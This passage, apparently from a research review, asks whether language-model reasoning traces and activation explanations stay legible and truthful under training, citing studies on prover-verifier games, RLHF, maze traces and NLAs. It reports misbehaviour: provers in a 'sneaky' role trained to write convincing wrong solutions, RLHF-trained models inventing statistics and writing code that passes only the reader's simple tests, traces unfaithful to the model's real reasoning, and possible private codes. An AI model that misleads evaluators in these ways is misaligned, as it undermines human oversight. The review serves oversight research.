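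People's mistakes were quite specific, though. In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and readers must pick the earlier sentence that affects the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most would probably pick the one that gives the sprint's length, but the right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing the sentence with the number makes no difference, perhaps because the model can get the number from the problem itself. Removing the filler makes the model write a different opening, "So first, maybe I should find".

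The explanation that the model wrote "60 meters" because the problem gives that number is reasonable, even though it is the wrong answer to the question. Deleting one sentence at a time can't detect information that appears twice, and it can also detect changes that hardly matter. In another question, the deletion changed "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4" to a sentence that works out 25% of 16 with decimals, which is the same calculation done another way.

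The study shows that people can't tell which sentences steer a model's next words, but not that they would be wrong about the method behind an answer, which an auditor would usually care about more. Levy and colleagues also gave the quiz only to people. Another model might have done just as badly, and then the difficulty of the quiz would explain the result, rather than a difference between human and model readers.

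The study also does not tie the misreading to training. It has no comparison with traces from before reinforcement learning, and the words in the published examples have their ordinary meanings. *State over Tokens* (2025) offers a way to describe the result without assuming language drift. It distinguishes reasoning tokens, which carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, from reasoning text, which is the same tokens read as English. "Let me break this down" has almost no content as English, but as part of the model's input it can still change what the model generates next.

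### Traces about the wrong maze

English traces are hard to verify, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used traces in a formal notation. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces were logs of A\*, a standard search algorithm, which recorded each cell the algorithm considered and the distances it calculated. A program can replay such a log to check whether every step is valid.

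They then shuffled the logs so that each maze came with the search log from a different maze. The table shows results for models trained and tested on the same type of maze.

| Training examples | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | |
| Solutions with the right logs | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Solutions with logs from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

Irrelevant traces helped as much as correct ones. With a second set of models and an unfamiliar type of maze, irrelevant traces led to 95.4% correct paths, compared with 62.1% for correct traces. In a smaller experiment, shuffling only some of the traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than whether a trace is correct for its problem.

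Anyone who knows A\* and believes one of the irrelevant traces would be wrong about how the model found its path. But no person read these traces, and the falsehood came from the training data, not from a reward. It is also unclear whether the models used the traces' content. They may have benefited mainly from the extra computation that writing a long trace allows, so the result isn't evidence of a private code.

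The same paper measures how rewarding only the answer affects true traces. One model was trained on correct logs of mazes with randomly placed walls. Reinforcement learning on its final paths raised its share of correct paths from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Most of that drop comes from newly solved mazes. Out of every 100 mazes, the number with a correct path and a valid trace fell from about 46 to 39, while the number with a correct path and an invalid trace rose from about 11 to 50. Another model, trained on the mazes in the table, kept nearly all its traces valid after the same reinforcement learning. Rewarding only answers can therefore make traces much less reliable without changing how they look, but it doesn't always do so.

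### Illegible, misread or neither

| Text | Human readers | Best reading of the result |
|---|---|---|
| BabelTele, from Zhu and colleagues | University students answering 30 questions | Illegible to people and usable by many models, because a prompt asked for it |
| Gibberish prompts found by search | No comprehension score | Illegible on sight, and usable by models that never trained with a writer |
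| Prompts revised by a language model | The researchers themselves | Mostly neither, with a few misleading remnants |
| R1 traces, from Bhambri and colleagues | 100 raters | Tiring, but neither illegibility nor misreading |
| School mathematics traces, from Levy and colleagues | 80 people answering 50 questions | Misreading of which sentences affect later ones |
| Maze logs, from Valmeekam and colleagues | None | Neither, though a reader who trusted the logs would go wrong |

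Researchers did not show in any of these cases that training a writer on a model's score had made its text harder for people to understand. The clearest examples of illegible text came from an instruction or a token-by-token search, and the clearest examples of misreading involved traces that nobody had compared with earlier versions. The maze experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of a reward, but it had no human readers. Researchers could fill part of this gap by giving Levy and colleagues' quiz to people and to independent models, using traces from the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

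## Trials of ways to keep explanations readable and true

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI models to solve school mathematics problems and measured how well people could tell right solutions from wrong ones. They showed people solutions from the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and also tested a way to keep the solutions readable.

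When the reward depended only on the answer, the model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from a less heavily trained model. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make text harder for people to use. But no model read the solutions during this training, so the damage came from the lack of any reader.

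### A weaker model as the reader

The remedy adds a reader. Kirchner's group calls the writer the prover and the scorer the verifier, which is a much smaller model with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones, using an even mixture of both from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
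2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning against this verifier. A prompt randomly gives it one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it should write convincing right solutions, and in the "sneaky" role convincing wrong ones.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models restart from their original weights.

The reward depends on the verifier's score relative to the average for other attempts at the same problem. The scores below are invented.

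| Role | Answer | Verifier's score, relative to average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Helpful | Wrong | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sneaky | Wrong | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Sneaky | Right | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Either | Either | Below average | −1 |

The verifier keeps learning from the prover's output, so the two could in principle co-adapt. For example, the helpful prover might begin every solution with the same phrase, and the verifier might learn to treat that phrase as a sign of correctness. The sneaky role works against this because a sneaky solution can begin with the same phrase, which then no longer helps the verifier distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

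This protection depended on the details of the reward. Kirchner's group also tried giving a fixed penalty to every answer that didn't suit the role. Under that penalty, helpful and sneaky solutions stayed so different in style that a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training, so a verifier could succeed by recognising the style without checking the mathematics. With the reward in the table, the classifier's accuracy fell from almost perfect at the end of the first round to near chance in the last.

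In the human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements of whether solutions were right, with 45 seconds for each. Their accuracy and speed on the helpful prover's solutions improved from round to round. By the end they judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, although the prover now solved substantially more problems.

Training against the verifier preserved legibility but did not raise it above its starting level. The original model had learned from human-written derivations, which probably made its solutions fairly clear already. Even so, this is the best evidence that training against a model reader can help human readers. The reward included no human judgement of the text, yet people could check these solutions much better than those from the prover rewarded only for right answers.

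The verifier's size seems to matter. With a verifier a tenth of the usual size, the prover produced repetitive nonsense about "useful notations". With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility poor, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier too similar to itself, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, NLAs are at a disadvantage, because their verbalizer and reconstructor are copies of the same model.

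Known answers may matter even more. In another version, the prover was not assigned a role, and its reward was the verifier's score alone. People's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. The pilot had ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. But it suggests that the prover's reward must depend on the right answer as well as the verifier's score. Unlike mathematics problems, descriptions of an internal state usually have no answer key.

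In the same pilot, people found sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds. The small verifier and the human contractors apparently miss some of the same flaws, which is encouraging for the use of model readers. But it also means this training makes the model better at misleading people.

The training also rewards only legibility, which Kirchner and colleagues distinguish from an account of how the model reasoned.

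### The cost in accuracy

OpenAI reports that the helpful prover's accuracy improved half as much as it did when training rewarded only right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the one rewarded only for right answers. They repeated the training with small open models, a 7-billion-parameter Llama prover and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen verifier, and found a larger tax.

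| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Rewarded only for right answers | 57.0% |
| Trained in the original game | 22.3% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |

The last row shows their remedy, which Kirchner's group had also suggested. One model, the solver, is trained only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work for the verifier and loses reward if it changes the answer. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so the tax almost disappeared. Kim and Lee suggest that the tax in the original game may also arise because the prover cannot reason before writing its proof.

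Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations, and one of their examples gives some reason to doubt it. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The untrained translator wrote a long-winded solution that ended by adding 42 and 126. After eight rounds of training, the translation was much shorter, but it calculated 126 for today and then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. Kim and Lee present it as a proof that gets straight to the point, but it leaves out the step that a person would need to check. This is only one example, and most readers could do the sum themselves.

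Kim and Lee call the translator faithful when its answer matches the solver's. A translator can meet this standard without describing how the solver reached the answer, so it could replace an unreadable argument with a tidy one that the solver never used. This may be acceptable for a proof, which a reader can check directly, but it would defeat the purpose of a trace that people read to catch misbehaviour.

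Training against a weak reader might also tailor explanations only to that reader's quirks. Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence against this. Their two weak students ranked models' traces very similarly (a correlation of 0.90), and a somewhat stronger student from a third developer largely agreed with both. So a trace that helps one small model tends to help others, though none of these rankings involved people.

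### People as the scorer

A more obvious remedy is to have people score the text. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model that imitates human judgements. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the resulting text helped or misled real people.

One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. A reward model scored its answers, and was trained either on judgements of such arguments (the specific reward) or on general preferences between chatbot answers (the general reward). Another model wrote programs and was rewarded if a program passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because people checking programs tend to write a few simple tests. After training, 35 experienced readers had three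 minutes to judge each story answer, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program.

| | Story questions, specific reward | Story questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Human judgements that were wrong, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

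The outputs hardly became more correct. The trained model's wrong answers contained better invented evidence, such as statistics and quotations, and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so people relied on running tests. One such program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

The words here have their ordinary meanings and people understand them, so there is no private code. Approval is an imperfect target because it measures whether a text satisfies a hurried reader who can't check everything. In a further experiment, Wen's group rewarded correctness directly. Accuracy rose, and people accepted wrong outputs far less often than after training on approximations of human approval.

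Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. The remaining text was not enough to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models received none of the story. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, but it could still learn to write convincing answers.

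They reran the version with the general reward using full stories, a newer Llama model and a prompt that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. They conclude that no reward hacking occurred, because they define it as reward going up while accuracy goes down. That definition would not cover a model that becomes more persuasive at the same accuracy, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

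Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. For programming, they found that training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen's human results therefore still hold for those particular models, but they are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where the scorer normally sees the full question.

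These trials may be better evidence about explanations of internal states. People who rate a paragraph about an activation can't see what the activation contains, just as Wen's reward models had no access to the story. These raters would probably reward plausible paragraphs, whether or not they were true.

### A reward for staying in one language

Developers can also keep the original scorer and add a term to the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the successor to R1-Zero, adds a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the reasoning trace that belong to the intended language. DeepSeek tested it on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the language stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and programming scores were slightly lower.

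That is a small drawback, but the reward doesn't fully solve even the narrow problem of language mixing. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that R1 still mixes languages, and that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese script made them considerably better at questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. *Think Natively* (2025) found that a small multilingual model became more accurate when trained without the reward for answering in the user's language, but it then answered every question in English.

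In both studies, the models seem to benefit from using languages they know well, not from writing explanations that people can't read. But a Hindi speaker who reads no English could no longer read the explanation.

Counting words also doesn't measure whether they make sense. The "disclaim disclaim synergy" passage from o3 would score perfectly for consistency because every word in it is English.

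### Rewards against false claims in NLAs

The usual NLA reward barely depends on whether an explanation is true, so researchers have tried adding a reward that does. Dingeto rewarded the verbalizer for writing clauses that the reconstructor relied on, by selecting the best attempts and by reinforcement learning. Measured reliance rose in both cases, but a separate audit of single claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the measure counted as a clause. Even a successful version might not have helped, because the verbalizer could also earn this reward by writing in a private code.

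Checking claims against the source text is more direct. A researcher training an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, found that about 90% of the specific claims in its explanations had no support in the text. Replacing the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind lowered FVE, the reconstruction score, by an average of 0.219. Rewriting the topic and style but keeping those details lowered it by only 0.072. The details therefore carried much of the information, although most were false.

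Dingeto detected reliance on only about 2% of claims, but changed one claim at a time. Here all the details changed at once, perhaps including quotations of the passage's last words.

The researcher then added a reward term equal to the share of names and numbers in the explanation that also appear in the original text.

| Extra training steps with the new term | Names and numbers found in the text | FVE |
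|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 0.413 |
| 400 | 26.8% | 0.417 |
| 800 | 41.7% | 0.419 |

The share more than tripled, and reconstruction did not get worse. Model judges preferred the new explanations 83.6% of the time. We would expect this from the signalling games when wordings otherwise earn about the same reward.

The check is crude, however. If the text says that Jake bought 17 apples, the claim that Jake sold 17 apples gets a full score. The verbalizer could also raise its score by naming fewer things or copying more of the text. The method can't check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested, because no string in the text would confirm it.

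Denamganaï proposes a different addition, so far untested. Training would set a true account of an activation against close rivals that are false in one detail, and penalise the NLA unless the true account wins by some margin. In the simplest form, the penalty is

max(0, γ − s_true + s_false)

where γ is the margin, s_true is the score of the true account and s_false is the score of the best false one. With a margin of 0.10 and scores of 0.84 and 0.83, for example, the penalty would be 0.09. It reaches zero only when the true account leads by the full 0.10.

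To build such pairs, someone must already know which account is true. Denamganaï accepts that this is possible for claims about the input text but not for claims about what the model plans or intends, which matter most for oversight. If Dingeto is right that activations often lack the specific facts, a verbalizer also can't truthfully report "trademark" rather than "copyright" when the activation doesn't distinguish them. If training pushes it to separate the two accounts anyway, it might learn to guess or to develop a code with its reconstructor.

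### Changing the model under explanation

If the facts are missing from an activation, no reward for the verbalizer can put them there. Dingeto's RECAP therefore trains the explained model itself. Small linear classifiers, called heads, read the model's activations at a chosen layer and try to predict content that the researcher has selected in advance. The model trains on both tasks together:

total loss = language loss + w × head loss

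where w sets the weight of the heads. The model can lower the second term only by keeping the selected content in a form that a simple classifier can read. To make sure that the model and the heads haven't merely adapted to each other, Dingeto evaluates the result with new probes, trained separately afterwards.

In the sandbox of template stories, the selected content became perfectly readable by new probes in all five runs. The language loss rose by only 0.001 nats, or about 0.1% in perplexity. New NLAs trained on these models stated the selected content truthfully almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. An independent reconstructor could use the explanations almost as well as the original one. The gap between their scores was about 0.003, compared with 0.17 to 0.38 in ordinary runs.

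Results on Pythia-160M, the small pretrained model, were more mixed. Here the selected content was whether certain words had occurred in the text. The last column gives the probe's accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Selected words | Head training | Rise in language loss (nats) | Accuracy of a new probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.77–0.80 |
| 8 | Simple, full weight | 0.047 | 1.00 |
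| 64 | Simple, full weight | 0.064 | 0.95–0.97 |
| 64 | Balanced, a tenth of the weight | 0.010 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 512 | Balanced, full weight | 0.14–0.20 | 0.97–0.99 |

"Balanced" training gives rare words more influence. Without it, the heads for 512 words achieved a low loss by nearly always predicting that a word was absent, and a new probe could recover nothing useful. Balanced training allowed the probe to succeed but raised perplexity by about 15% to 22%. For 64 words, the increase was about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero in three runs.

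Yet a new verbalizer stated the selected content truthfully only 44% to 46% of the time, up from nearly zero without RECAP. A person who read only the explanation would still be misled more often than not. The activation contained the information, but the verbalizer failed to report much of it.

RECAP may therefore be more useful for checking explanations than for writing them. Dingeto had an adversary edit lies into explanations while keeping the reconstruction score high, and the edits removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. The RECAP probe still detected the lies with a score of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model scored 0.51, no better than guessing.

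RECAP requires the researcher to choose the content in advance and label it correctly, which is easy for words in a text but not for a model's intentions. It keeps that content readable at one layer but doesn't show that the model uses it there. Developers also have to train the explained model differently, which an outside auditor can't do.

### How the trials compare

| Trial | What it protects | Main cost | Tested on people? |
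|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | People's ability to check a solution | About half of the gain in accuracy | Yes, 75 contractors |
| Separate translator | A small model's ability to check a solution | Almost none in accuracy; the text may not reflect the solver's reasoning | No |
| Training on approximate human approval | Neither wording nor truth, in Wen's set-up | People accept more wrong answers | Yes, 45 evaluators |
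| Language-consistency reward | Choice of language | Slightly worse programming | No |
| Reward for reliance on clauses | Neither | The verbalizer rearranges its sentences | No |
| Reward for names found in the text | Truth of names and numbers | None in reconstruction | No |
| True accounts against close false ones | Truth, if it works | Unknown | No |
| RECAP | Truth of content chosen in advance | From 0.001 to 0.20 nats of language loss | No |

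Keeping explanations readable and keeping them true are largely separate problems. A language-consistency reward would give full marks to "Names of Roman emperors" as a description of a neuron that responds to deadlines. If the reward were instead for names found in the text, an unreadable list would get full marks as long as every name on it appeared there. Each reward had only a small downside, which suggests that combining them might be practical, but none of these trials tested a combination.

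Both trials with human readers tested whether people could tell a right answer from a wrong one. This test makes sense for a mathematics solution or a program, but none of the trials with NLAs included a comparable one.
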